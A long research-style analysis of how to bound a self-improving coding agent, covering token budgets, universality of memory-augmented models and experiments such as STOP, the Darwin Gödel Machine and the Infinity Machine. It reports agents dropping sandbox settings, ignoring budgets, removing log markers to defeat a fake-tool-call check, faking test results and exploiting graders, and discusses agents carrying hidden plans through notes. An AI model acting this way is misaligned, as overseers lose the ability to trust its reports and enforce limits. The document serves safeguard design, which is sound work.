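A code reviewer may need to know whether the parser can reach the code that opens network connections through any chain of function calls. This is an instance of the general problem of finding a path through a network of one-way links. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer cannot solve the general problem with no intermediate tokens, or with only about log *n* of them. About *n*² intermediate tokens are enough.

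These results show that a fixed output cap becomes more restrictive as the input gets longer. In the running example, the model may write up to 4,000 tokens per call. It reads 5,000 tokens in the first call and 299,000 in the fiftieth, so the cap falls from 80% of the input to just over 1%. Capping input at 20,000 tokens would keep the output cap at 20% of the input or more, though the model would see less of the program. The results compare rates of growth, so they don't show how large a program the model can analyse with 4,000 tokens.

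The theory describes what a transformer with ideal weights could compute, and a trained model may fail on problems well within that range. The results in the last two rows also depend on a slightly unusual transformer design, but the upper limits hold with or without it. According to a later survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

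The reasoning bound applies only to work the model does itself. If the runtime offered a tool that traces function calls, the model could answer the question about the parser with one short request. The tool would do the search, and the model would need tokens only for the request and the result.

### Short calls that add up

Text saved between calls weakens the reasoning bound further. On its own, a language model that can read only a limited amount of text and always gives the same reply to the same prompt is equivalent to a finite automaton. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proves that adding an external memory, which a simple program reads and updates between calls, lets the system carry out any computation.

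The proof uses a small Python program that repeats one cycle. It fetches a prompt from memory, fills in stored values and sends the result to the model. It then scans the reply for new values, saves them and uses one to select the next prompt. Schuurmans wrote prompts that made this system imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any algorithm if it has unlimited memory. Each call performs one step. The model receives the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading, and replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

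This machine needs only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all of them on a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights, and every reply was correct. Because the model was set to always give the same reply to the same prompt, those 29 checks cover a computation of any length. Each reply fits on a single line, so none would reach a cap of 4,000 tokens.

The agent in the running example could follow a similar cycle. If it can't trace every function call within one reply, it can list the functions it has reached and those it still has to check, then continue in the next model call. During a run, this list stays in the conversation. A file in the proposals folder can preserve it if the runtime trims the conversation or the run reaches its fiftieth call. The cap then limits how much the model does in each call but not the length of the whole computation.

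One objection to the 2023 result is that the Python program does some of the computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, accept that this weakens the result, and they remove the external memory and the program that scans replies. With a single system prompt, another Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a different universal system. The model's own output serves as the memory and may grow without limit. A cap on output would interrupt that process, but a runtime could resume it by continuing the text in a new call. The 2023 result remains closer to the self-improving agent, which has an external memory.

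A more practical objection is that both proofs allow unlimited calls and memory. At one machine step per call, the running example would complete only 50 steps in a run, which is very little computation. A model can do much more than one step per call, but it can also make mistakes and carry them into later calls. Schuurmans describes the 2023 system as brittle. Not every model he tried could run it, and he never got reliable replies to instructions with both an "if" and an "else". So the proofs show that capping the length of each reply can't rule out an agent carrying out a long hidden plan through its notes, but not that the agent could do so easily.

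The per-call cap may still make long plans easier to notice. Some models keep their reasoning hidden within a call, but anything the next call needs has to pass through the conversation or a file, and the runtime can record both. A smaller cap splits a long computation across more calls, which gives the runtime more chances to record intermediate steps. None of these papers tests whether a reviewer would recognise a harmful plan from these records, and an agent could write notes that only its later runs would understand.

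### Which quantities need a total budget

*Beyond Token Savings* distinguishes the largest prompt in any single call from the total tokens in a run. A per-call limit restricts the largest prompt, but the total can keep growing as long as the agent makes calls. Limiting spending therefore requires a total token budget. The running example has a total budget for output tokens but none for input tokens.

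The runtime can enforce a budget in money by checking the worst case before each call. Let *M* be the budget, *S* the amount already spent, *I* the number of tokens in the next prompt and *c* the output cap. The runtime refuses the call if

*S* + *pI* + *qc* > *M*.

Here *p* should be the highest input price that might apply, including any charge for storing text in a cache. This check depends on the per-call cap, because without it the runtime couldn't bound the cost of the next call. With a budget of $10 and no caching, the agent in the example could make 25 calls for $9.70. That is half the calls for 28% of the original bill, because later calls cost more.

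A token budget is easier to misread because the developer has to decide whether text counts again each time the runtime sends it. Anthropic's advisory task budget counts it only once. In the running example, it would count about 300,000 tokens when the runtime had sent 7.6 million.

The budget must also cover spending across runs, because the 50-call limit resets with each run. If a scheduler started the agent every hour, the uncached bill could reach $825.60 a day without any run exceeding its limit. A monthly spending limit on the provider account would prevent this, as long as the agent cannot change it.

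Total computation also needs a limit that applies across runs. The developer can limit the total number of calls, or clear the proposals folder between runs so that no computation can continue from one run to the next. Clearing the folder would also delete the notes the agent uses to improve.

Storage is less urgent, and a limit on the size of the folder would be enough to control it. At about four characters per token, 200,000 tokens of ordinary text take up roughly 800 kB, so a year of nightly runs would produce less than 300 MB.

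A token cap low enough to stop the agent from leaking a short secret or writing a short harmful instruction would also stop it from doing useful work. A password takes only a few tokens, so the developer has to keep the agent from reading it. A note telling later runs to ignore the type-checker's warnings might take 20 tokens.

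## Experiments on self-improving agents under enforced limits

Researchers have built several self-improving agents that worked within a sandbox, a time limit or a budget. All of these agents could run code, so their results are more relevant to the write limit and budgets than to the no-execution rule. They also show that an agent can escape a limit without any hostile intent. If programs score better when they ignore a limit, a system that keeps whichever program scores best can end up keeping one that ignores it.

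### STOP, an improver that improves itself

An early example, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), began with a short program called an improver. The improver takes a scoring function *u*, a current solution *s* (usually code) and access to a language model *L*. It prompts the model for several better versions of the solution, scores them and returns the best.

Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can also work on its own source. If *I*(*t*) is the improver after *t* rounds, then

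*I*(*t*) = *I*(*t* − 1)(*û*, *I*(*t* − 1), *L*).

Here *û* is the average score of the solutions an improver produces on a set of practice tasks. In each round, the current improver uses the model, whose weights never change, to generate several candidate successors. It tests them on the practice tasks, and the best one replaces it.

With GPT-4, one to three rounds of self-improvement raised the average score on a problem about finding a hidden rule in noisy data. One improved version of the improver also beat the original on five other tasks, by 1.5 to 54 percentage points. With GPT-3.5, the average score fell.

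### Budget rules that the system did not enforce

Zelikman and colleagues set three budgets for each improver: how often it could score a solution, how often it could call the model, and how many replies it could request per call. When the system did not strictly enforce these budgets, most of the early programs kept to them anyway. But the programs that ignored them performed better, so the improver selected those. Zelikman and colleagues give no counts for this pattern.

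Such selection could work quickly. If one candidate in 100 ignores the budget, and any candidate that does scores best, an improver choosing among ten candidates has a 9.6% chance of picking a rule-breaker in a given round and a 63% chance of picking at least one within ten rounds. Once picked, the rule-breaking program produces the next candidates. This can happen without the model intending it, because the selection depends only on the score.

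The location of the rules also mattered. Zelikman and colleagues first put the budgets in the improver's own text, but the model often dropped them in its revisions as a "simplification". They then moved the budgets to the description of the scoring function, which the improver could read but was not rewriting. They also built limits into the software object that the improver used to call the model. At least one proposed program tried to create a new object with a larger allowance.

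In the running example, the runtime enforces the limits on calls and tokens, so the agent would gain nothing if a maintainer merged a prompt that no longer mentioned them. The runtime does not enforce a rule that exists only in the prompt, such as "open at most ten files per task". An edit that drops such a rule may well improve results, and a maintainer who merges whatever scores best would then select that edit, just as STOP did.

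### Ten thousand rewrites and a sandbox setting

Zelikman and colleagues measured how often models dropped the sandbox. They added a setting to the original improver that made it run candidate code in a restricted environment, then had each model write 10,000 independent improvements of that program. In a second version of the test, they added a comment beside the setting with an instruction not to change it.

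| Share of rewrites that dropped the sandbox | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 0.42% (0.31% to 0.57%) | 0.12% (0.07% to 0.21%) |
| Program with the warning comment | 0.46% (0.35% to 0.61%) | 0.17% (0.11% to 0.27%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Both rates rose slightly with the warning, but the increases could be due to chance. For GPT-4, the figures are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about a half. When the model commented on removing the sandbox, it gave efficiency or a similar reason.

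The counts came from searching the text of each program for two strings, a crude static check of a kind that an agent under the no-execution rule could run. The search counts programs that contain one of the strings only in a comment and misses programs that avoid the sandbox in some other way, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Zelikman and colleagues considered the models' methods simple enough to detect easily, but they were writing about the models of 2023.

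If each rewrite independently had a 0.42% chance of dropping the sandbox setting, a run of 80 rewrites would have a 29% chance of including at least one that did. The test involved no selection between rewrites, so it doesn't show whether such rewrites would have been kept. GPT-4 dropped the setting more than three times as often as GPT-3.5, but two old models are too few to tell whether the rate rises with ability.

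The sandbox setting was a line in the program the model was rewriting. A setting in the runtime would probably have survived the same rewrites, although Zelikman and colleagues did not compare the two.

### Two coding agents from 2025

STOP's improvers worked on small algorithmic problems. Two later systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (Robeyns and colleagues) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), apply the same idea to full coding agents, which open files, run shell commands and edit their own Python code. Both keep an archive of earlier versions and score each new one on coding tasks. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the best version so far always writes the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks each new version's parent at random, favouring versions that score well and have few working descendants.

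| | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The safety discussion relies on monitoring and evaluation and names no sandbox | Isolated sandboxes with limited network access |
| Time limit | 300 seconds per problem | A strict limit on each execution |
| Cost limit | The score penalises cost up to $10 per problem | The published list of safeguards includes no spending ceiling |
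| Oversight | Human monitoring, and a second LLM that can stop the agent | Human monitoring and a traceable history of changes |
| Total cost | About $7,000 for 15 iterations | About $22,000 and two weeks for 80 iterations |
| Result on a sample of SWE-bench Verified (software problems from real projects) | From 17% to 51%, with a peak of 53% | From 20% to 50% |

The Self-Improving Coding Agent paper does not mention a sandbox, although the agent may have run in one. Its published safety case therefore relies on people and evaluations to detect problems, whereas Zhang and colleagues also restrict what a faulty agent could reach.

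Robeyns and colleagues put cost and time into the score:

*U* = 0.5 · accuracy + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time/300 s)).

If the agent reaches 300 seconds, the system stops it and halves its score, *U*. Up to $10 per problem, each extra dollar lowers *U* as much as losing five percentage points of accuracy. Spending beyond $10 adds no further penalty, so the formula alone does not limit spending. Average costs stayed between $1.58 and $2.70 per problem.

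Selection is less likely to remove a limit of this kind, because spending more lowers the score. But an edit that raises accuracy by ten points can add almost $2 to the cost of every problem and still raise the score overall. A developer who can't afford the extra $2 also needs a hard budget.

The time limit also affected what counted as improvement. Robeyns and colleagues explain that much of the early gain came from faster file editing and lower cost, since the first version could only overwrite whole files and had five minutes per problem. They add that the short limit probably lowered the underlying model's starting scores. Part of the rise from 17% to 51% therefore came from the agent learning to work within the time limit.

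The second LLM, called the overseer, checks the running agent every 30 seconds by default and can send it a message or cancel its work. But the agent is allowed to edit the overseer along with its tools, so the overseer is part of the scaffold by the definitions used here. If the overseer's calls count towards the cost, an edit that called it less often could raise the score. Putting the overseer in the runtime would prevent the agent from editing it.

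### Tampering with a check

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the archive and the choice of parents outside the agent's control. Zhang and colleagues still found that an agent could defeat a check without editing the functions that performed it.

The researchers had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the agent, sometimes faked tool calls when its prompt became very long. It wrote a request and an invented result as ordinary text, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. In a separate experiment, they tasked the system with removing this fault. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, and the scoring functions counted a call as faked if the markers appeared in the model's own text. The maximum score was 2.

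One version scored 1.67 through genuine changes, such as deleting invented tool results from the output. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them. The fault remained, but the scoring functions could no longer detect it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden these functions from the agent, and they report that such tampering was more frequent when the functions were visible. They give no rates, and each version worked on only three tasks.

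The write limit protected the scoring functions, but the markers they relied on came from code that the agent could edit. The running example would have the same gap if its scoring script counted type-checker warnings in a log that the agent saved in the proposals folder. The agent can't change the script, but it could raise its score by leaving warnings out of the log. The runtime should therefore write any record that the scoring script uses.

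Hiding the grader is harder in the running example, because the agent is allowed to read the whole repository. The maintainers could move the scoring script out of the repository, but the agent would have less information about what they want it to improve.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues monitored performance and code changes and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. A separate model that suggested improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, but the researchers checked manually and found no sign that agents had copied answers from them. Ordinary failure was far more common, since only 51.3% of the agents generated on SWE-bench could still make basic code edits. The system tested this by running the agents, which an agent under the no-execution rule can't do.

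### The Infinity Machine's kernel and genome

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent from October 2026 that has a clearer boundary between what it may edit and what it may not. One independent researcher built and ran it. Agents called proposers work on problems whose answers a program or dataset can check. Each proposer has a shell and up to about an hour in a fresh sandbox. A separate loop lets the system edit the scaffold that directs the proposers.

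Ganesan divides the system into a kernel and a genome. The kernel, which corresponds to the runtime here, holds the scoring programs, the version history, the budget controls and the rules for accepting edits, and no agent can write to it. The genome holds the prompts, tools, skills, a "playbook" of lessons from earlier runs, and the procedure of the meta agent, which proposes edits. Ganesan puts anything the agent may have a legitimate reason to change in the genome, except what would let it change its own grade.

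The kernel records tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's account, which avoids the gap in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment. Each solution is scored in a separate sandbox that has no network access by default and never contains the scoring programs, login details or hidden test data. A proposer sees only its public score. If a task has hidden data, a private score that no agent sees decides the result.

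### A static check, then a trial

When the meta agent proposes an edit to the genome, the kernel first runs a static check. The edit may change only files on permitted paths, must leave every kernel file unchanged byte for byte, and may touch at most 12 files. Rice's theorem does not rule out these checks, because they depend only on the files' text and location.

The check resembles the write limit in the running example, but it also limits the number of files. It doesn't limit their length or evaluate their contents, so a misleading note in a permitted file would pass, as would a tool that misbehaves only when it runs.

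The kernel then compares the edited agent with the current one, called the incumbent, on tasks that include writing a parser and colouring a graph, and on a second set of tasks that it keeps separate. One edit written by the system itself had reached this stage. It consisted of four pieces of advice drawn from 16 earlier runs, including to list what earlier runs had already tried and to run a 60-second pilot before committing to a long search.

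| Measure | Rule for accepting an edit | Incumbent | With the four pieces of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the first set of tasks | No more than 0.03 below the incumbent | 0.927 | 0.944 |
| Score on the separate set | No more than 0.03 below the incumbent | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cost | At most 1.5 times the incumbent | $2.72 | $5.50 |

The kernel rejected the edit because it cost 2.02 times as much as the incumbent, as the advice had led the agent to run more experiments. The trial cost $8.22 and took 57 minutes. The gain was 0.017, which Ganesan regards as within the noise for a single trial. A gain of more than 0.3 would have gone to a person for review, since such a large jump might mean a scoring error.

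Four sentences of sensible-looking advice doubled the agent's token use without any change to its code. The static check could not have predicted this, because the advice was in a permitted place and contained nothing suspicious. In the running example, a note like this would take effect at the next run without any test of its effect on token use. The maintainers could improve on this by having the runtime hold new notes back, run the agent with and without them on a few analysis tasks, and compare token use. This would keep the no-execution rule, because the runtime can count tokens without the agent running any code.

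The rejection shows that the cost rule worked once. It provides little evidence about the static check, because Ganesan reports no edit that the check stopped. In an earlier trial, the meta agent proposed no change. Every discovery Ganesan reports came from the original genome, so there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. Ganesan made the changes that mattered most, such as rewriting the search strategies for mathematics and machine learning by hand, without putting them through the kernel's test.

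### The $7.15 run and the $4 cap

The Infinity Machine began with a budget for each session, which covers several proposers. The budget could prevent new proposers from starting, but it didn't stop one that was already running. In one session with a $10 budget, a single proposer worked for 40 minutes, read 2.1 million input tokens and cost $7.15, and the session ended at $13.88.

Ganesan then capped total spending on each run, at $4 by default. Before every model call, the kernel checks the total and ends the run if spending has reached the cap. This does not limit the tokens used in each call. Five of the 104 proposer runs in the main experiments reached the cap.

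Because the kernel checks only the money already spent, the last call can still push a run over the limit. In the running example, the first 14 calls cost up to $3.58 at the uncached prices used earlier. A check on past spending would allow a fifteenth call and end at $4.02, whereas the worst-case check described earlier would stop at 14. That run exceeds the $4 limit by only two cents, but the excess can approach the price of one call, which grows with the conversation. The cap also limits the session total only loosely. A session that had spent just under $10 and then started two proposers at once could finish near $18.

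A budget that stops an agent mid-task can also destroy its work. When one proposer reached a separate step limit, the kernel discarded everything it had done. The kernel now saves the latest state as the agent works, and proposers have instructions to keep their solution up to date. The agent in the running example could reach its fiftieth call after saving only one of two files that belong together. The runtime should mark such a proposal as incomplete, or a maintainer might merge half a change.

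### Exploiting a grader without editing it

Infinity Machine agents could not edit the kernel's scoring programs, but proposers exploited weaknesses in them four times, usually within a single round. One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers, measured by its number of adjustable values. A proposer turned four of the five values into constants in the code and claimed that the network had only one. The network worked as before, and stricter counting put the total back at five. In a search for planets, a proposer noticed that the scoring rules did not cap credit for certain kinds of event, and submitted 279 of them.

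STOP had a similar problem. One scoring function was written for predictions in an array of a particular shape. An improved program returned a different shape and scored more than 1,000% accuracy. In all these cases the score came from a mistake in the grader, so a write limit would not have helped.

In two of the four Infinity Machine cases, the agents had described the loophole before Ganesan found it in the scores, once in a final message and once in a notebook. Ganesan concludes that reading the notebooks is an easy way to catch such problems. This is encouraging for designs in which people review saved text, but two cases are too few to estimate how often an agent would disclose a loophole. The defence Ganesan found effective combined hidden test data, known good and bad examples for testing the grader, and an independent reviewer.

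Even those precautions missed one error. In a mode where agents also write the scoring rules, one agent reversed the scale for a task, so a record-breaking solution would have scored lower than the existing record. The kernel had tested whether the grader accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether better solutions scored higher. An auditing agent and an independent checking agent also missed the mistake. No proposer found a better solution, so the error did no harm. Ganesan had made the same mistake on another task and noticed it before any proposer ran.

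### Rare breaches and short records

Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not search the run records systematically. Ganesan describes this as an absence of observed incidents, not a measured rate.

Even a thorough search of the experiments' 131 recorded proposer runs could easily miss a rare behaviour. If each run had carried the 0.42% chance of a breach that Zelikman and colleagues measured for a single GPT-4 rewrite, there would have been about a 58% chance of no breaches in all 131. At that rate, a researcher would need about 710 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The rate gives only a sense of scale, because an hour of work by an agent is not comparable to one rewrite, and the Infinity Machine's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, are much newer than GPT-4.

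Running enough trials to measure rare events is expensive. Zhang and colleagues spent $22,000 to produce 80 new agents and could repeat only the cheaper of their two main experiments, which they ran three times with similar results. Ganesan ran one to three sessions per problem and did not repeat trials or compare results with a single limit removed. STOP could measure a rate below 1% because each trial was a single short rewrite that a text search could check.

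The same approach would work for the cautious design. A developer could ask a current model for 10,000 independent proposals, run none of them, and use static checks to count how many would weaken a limit if merged. The count would miss well-disguised changes, as the string search did, but it would show how often a reviewer should expect obvious ones.

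## Experiments on agents that may not run code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of how much performance agents lose when they can't run code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, they gave coding agents the same bugs with and without permission to run tests, and the commercial agents fixed almost as many without it.

This is surprising because coding agents normally run tests often. Lin and colleagues studied 7,745 public records of attempts at SWE-bench problems and found that every combination of agent and model ran tests, with an average of 8.8 test runs per problem.

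### The same bugs with and without tests

The experiment covered 200 bugs from open-source projects, the first 100 in SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 in SWE-bench Verified. Three agents tried to fix every bug: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller model.

The researchers tested each agent in five settings, for a total of 3,000 attempts. In the first, the agent could not run tests or project scripts. The second allowed one test run, and the third allowed three. In the fourth, "cost-aware" setting, the agent could make any number of runs but was asked to weigh the cost of each. The fifth had no restrictions. The researchers then ran the official tests on each patch (a set of changes to the code) to see whether it fixed the bug.

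| Bugs fixed (%) | Prohibited | One run | Three runs | Cost-aware | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Prohibiting execution lowered the success rate of the two commercial agents by an average of 1.25 percentage points and made no difference on average for OpenCode. None of the six differences between the prohibited and unrestricted settings was statistically significant.

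OpenCode did best with a quota of one run, fixing twice as many Lite bugs as it did without execution. Lin and colleagues suggest that test output fills the small model's context window, so a single well-chosen run works better than many. Their counts don't fit this explanation, because the quota was only an instruction in the prompt and OpenCode didn't follow it. It attempted about 13 test runs per Lite bug under the quota, compared with 11 when it had no limit. Something else in the prompt may have helped, or the difference may be partly chance.

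Banning execution cut Claude Code's token use by 56% on Lite and 62% on Verified, and its running time by 48% and 54%. An average attempt on Verified took 63,000 tokens and just under ten minutes, instead of 167,000 tokens and about 21 minutes. OpenCode used 26% fewer tokens on Lite and 68% fewer on Verified. Codex's token use fell by only 13.5% and 0.9%, because it ran few tests even without a limit and used far more tokens on everything else. A developer who bans execution also doesn't have to maintain a working test environment for every project.

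### Why the tests helped so little

The commercial agents could usually find the faulty file by reading the code. On bugs that they fixed both with and without running code, they edited at least one correct file more than 95% of the time in either setting.

The agents' own tests also missed many of their mistakes. Lin and colleagues looked at repairs that failed the official tests even though the agent had run tests after its first edit. The agent's tests had passed at least once in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex. An agent that chooses its own tests can easily choose ones that its patch will pass.

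### How far the small gap can be trusted

The ban was weaker than the no-execution rule. The researchers told agents in the prompt not to run tests and left out the libraries the projects needed, but the agents kept a shell and a basic Python interpreter. Claude Code still attempted about 0.8 test runs per bug, and roughly half of those attempts showed whether a test had passed. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified experiment with Claude Code's permission settings blocking test commands. Claude Code fixed 63% of the bugs, four percentage points fewer than with unrestricted execution. It still had a shell for reading files, which the agent in the running example lacks.

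The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the rates are equal. In the original Verified comparison, Claude Code fixed six bugs only without execution and nine only with it. Those counts give a rough 95% confidence interval from a gain of 5 points under the ban to a loss of 11. Lin and colleagues also tested for equivalence, defined as a difference of less than five points, and established it in only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified. Pooling the results for both commercial agents narrows the interval to between a gain of about 2 points and a loss of about 4, but this treats all 400 comparisons as independent, although both agents worked on the same bugs. A large average loss on bugs like these therefore looks unlikely, but a loss of a few points is quite possible.

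Some of the fixes may also have been in the models' training data. A model that has memorised a fix has less need to test it, so the ban would appear to reduce performance less than it would on new code. Lin and colleagues respond that Claude Code produced identical patches in the two settings for only 24% of bugs, and Codex for 1%. This makes word-for-word recitation an unlikely explanation, but a model can memorise the idea behind a fix and write it differently each time.

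They also point out that OpenCode's model finished training before the release of SWE-bench Verified. But Verified consists of older, public bugs, so the model could have seen their fixes during training. OpenCode also fixed so few bugs that the ban could make little difference.

The result is harder to apply to an agent that redesigns its own scaffold. A bug report describes a specific fault, and the commercial agents made a single edit in 54% to 66% of their attempts. A redesign may involve prompts, tools and control code, with no bug report to guide it. The study's closest evidence is a group of 13 Verified bugs whose official fixes changed at least four separate places in the code. Claude Code fixed six of these without execution and three with it. This is very weak evidence against the idea that tests matter more for larger changes, because the difference is only three bugs.

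A self-improving agent also needs to know which of its edits worked. In the bug-repair study, the researchers ran the official tests to determine which patches worked. An agent that fixes 63% of bugs without running code can't tell the good patches from the other 37%, and if it builds on all of them, its mistakes accumulate.

### Reading code in place of benchmark scores

Most self-improving coding agents use benchmark scores to decide which edits to keep. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, replaced the scores with the model's own reading of the code. (Ren also led the survey that supplied the update rule in the opening section.)

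The ELITE system starts each round by having the model read the agent's source code and a short history of earlier edits. The model proposes seven improvements, and the agent builds each one as a separate version of itself. The model then compares these versions, looks for changes that complement, duplicate or contradict one another, and writes a merged version containing the compatible ones. In one round, the merged version combined a change that made the shell tool report whether a command had failed with another that made it return long outputs in full.

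The table shows results with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three searches for every system except the starting agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine but also considers how well an agent's descendants perform. Both machines used the 60 SWE-bench Pro problems to guide their searches. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in six languages.

| Problems solved (%) | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
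|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE without its automatic checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

ELITE scored nearly as well as the competing methods on the problems used in their searches, and better on the other two sets. Its search cost about $8, compared with $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and $30 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, because no version had to attempt benchmark problems during the search. In a single search with Claude Opus 5.5 and a different starting agent, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%.

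However, ELITE's agent could still run code through a shell. Fixed scripts compiled and imported each version before the model could use it. For merged versions, they also ran the agent's main loop in short prepared scenarios. Without any of these checks, ten rounds of self-improvement left the agent worse than it began, as the last row shows.

That comparison removed every check at once, including some that need no execution, such as whether an edit stays within the permitted files. It therefore doesn't show how much of the damage the parser and type-checker in the running example could have prevented. The records of one search provide limited evidence. The checks rejected seven of the 48 separate versions, but six of these rejections were false alarms from a type check. Rice's theorem means any cautious checker will raise some false alarms. The seventh version had edited a file outside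 the permitted scope. The checks also rejected two of the seven merged versions, one for handling tool calls in the wrong order and the other for exceeding a limit on calls. ELITE looks for such faults by running the agent, and a type-checker would often miss them.

The checks also could not show whether a working version was an improvement. Ren and colleagues tested the agents after this search had ended and found that two of the five accepted updates had lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro, although the overall trend was upward. In the first round that produced an accepted update, all seven separate versions had started as plausible proposals from the same model. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other scored 3.3%.

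### Learning from records of earlier edits

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) also removed benchmark scores from the search, but used different feedback. Its agent reads records of earlier attempts to edit itself, including its reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and the resulting code changes. For instance, if an earlier version struggled to find something in a long file, the next may write a better search tool.

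Two lines of agents ran in parallel for ten generations, and each could read the other's latest record. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the better of the two final agents raised the success rate from 43.8% to 55.1% with GPT-5.6 models and from 65.2% to 73.0% with DeepSeek V4 models. The average score of the two final agents was higher than the starting agent's on all three benchmarks with both families of models, though one agent did slightly worse than the starting agent on one benchmark.

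Some of the gains were small. With the GPT models, the average on 120 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 75.0% to 76.2%, about one and a half problems. Removing the records lowered the averages on the same problems by two to three points. Yang and colleagues ran one search for each family of models, so they can't say how much the results would vary between searches.

SelfSearch resembles the cautious design in several respects. The agent edits a copy of itself, while a fixed runtime outside that copy controls the model, keeps the records and enforces the limits. Each model call can produce at most 8,192 or 16,384 tokens, depending on the model, and each editing session allows at most 513 calls and has no network access. But the agent has a shell and can test its changes, and its edited copy takes over in the next generation without review.

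A DeepSeek agent changed its search tool to show only the beginning and end of long lines, which could hide the matching text in the middle. An agent in the other lineage used the record of that change to repair the tool. The next agent in the first lineage then used the shell to reproduce the fault, adopted the repair and confirmed that the matching text stayed visible. An agent under the no-execution rule could have read the record and written the repair, but it could not have reproduced the fault or confirmed that the repair worked.

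Records of self-editing can also lead an agent to build tools useful only for self-editing. The GPT agents spent much of the second half of their search building and refining a reader for these records. The final agents used it on none of the 269 benchmark tasks that Yang and colleagues examined, although they often used other new tools, such as one for replacing an exact piece of text.

### An analyser that has to run

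An agent limited to static analysis might try to improve its own analysers. *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this for security checks. The agent starts with no rules and writes queries to find code that looks vulnerable. The queries run in Joern, a tool that represents a program as a searchable graph. A second model reviews the results and points out likely false alarms and missed vulnerabilities. Neither model sees the correct answers.

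The queries examine other programs without running them, but they are also programs, written in the general-purpose language Scala. The agent runs them in every round to see what they flag. In one case, a query for a type of database attack flagged code that handled its input safely. The agent read the flagged cases, added two exceptions and ran the query again. The no-execution rule would forbid running the query again, because the agent wrote it.

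Across eight runs on a benchmark of 1,230 small test programs, 78% of the alerts from the agent's queries pointed to real vulnerabilities, and the queries found 73% of the vulnerabilities present. The average F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.742. CodeQL, an established analyser, scored 0.70 after another agent had tuned it using the correct answers. When Melo and colleagues hid the critic's comments from the agent but still let it see what its queries flagged, the score was 0.713, which was not significantly lower. Seeing what the queries flagged may therefore have been enough to achieve most of the score, although the critic still chose the final set of queries in that test. Melo and colleagues did not test an agent that wrote queries without ever running them.

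Running a query shows what it flags, but not whether those findings are real vulnerabilities. The agent changed its queries in response to the critic's negative feedback, which removed 665 findings. Of these, 97 were real vulnerabilities, so about one removal in seven made the detector worse.

A developer could limit the linter's rules to a simple pattern language, so that the agent in the running example could improve its linter without breaking the no-execution rule. The runtime's own linter would read these patterns as data, and the agent would see what they flagged. The patterns couldn't open files or start programs, but they couldn't express everything a Joern query can.

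### What inspection can reveal about an edit

An agent that can only inspect code can reliably tell whether an edit parses and stays within the permitted files. A type-checker can find many mismatches between parts of the code, but it also raises some false alarms. The model can also spot missing features, such as failure reporting in a shell tool, and often write a sensible fix.

Inspection is much less reliable for behaviour that depends on the model's replies. The code may show that the agent can call a tool twice, but not how often it will. Inspection also cannot establish that an edit improves results on real tasks, because that depends on which tasks the agent receives and how the model responds to the new scaffold. The agent can only predict whether an edit will help, and ELITE's results suggest that such predictions are right often enough to produce progress over several rounds but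 too unreliable to trust for a single edit.

In the running example, the runtime can log how the current tools perform, and the agent can read those logs in place of running some experiments itself. It gets no such evidence about a proposed tool until a maintainer has merged it, so each edit takes effect before the agent can see how it performs.

The maintainers could shorten this delay by having a separate program test each proposal in a sandbox with no network access and write a brief report for the next run. The Infinity Machine relies on this kind of executed check. These tests would deliberately run the agent's code later, so the sandbox would have to provide the protection that the no-execution rule no longer gives.

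## Experiments on saved text that changes later behaviour

In the running example, proposed code has no effect until someone merges it, but a note can change the next run. Experiments on agents with fixed weights show that saved text can improve an agent, make it less careful, or carry an attacker's code and instructions into later runs.

### A strategy, skills and a playbook

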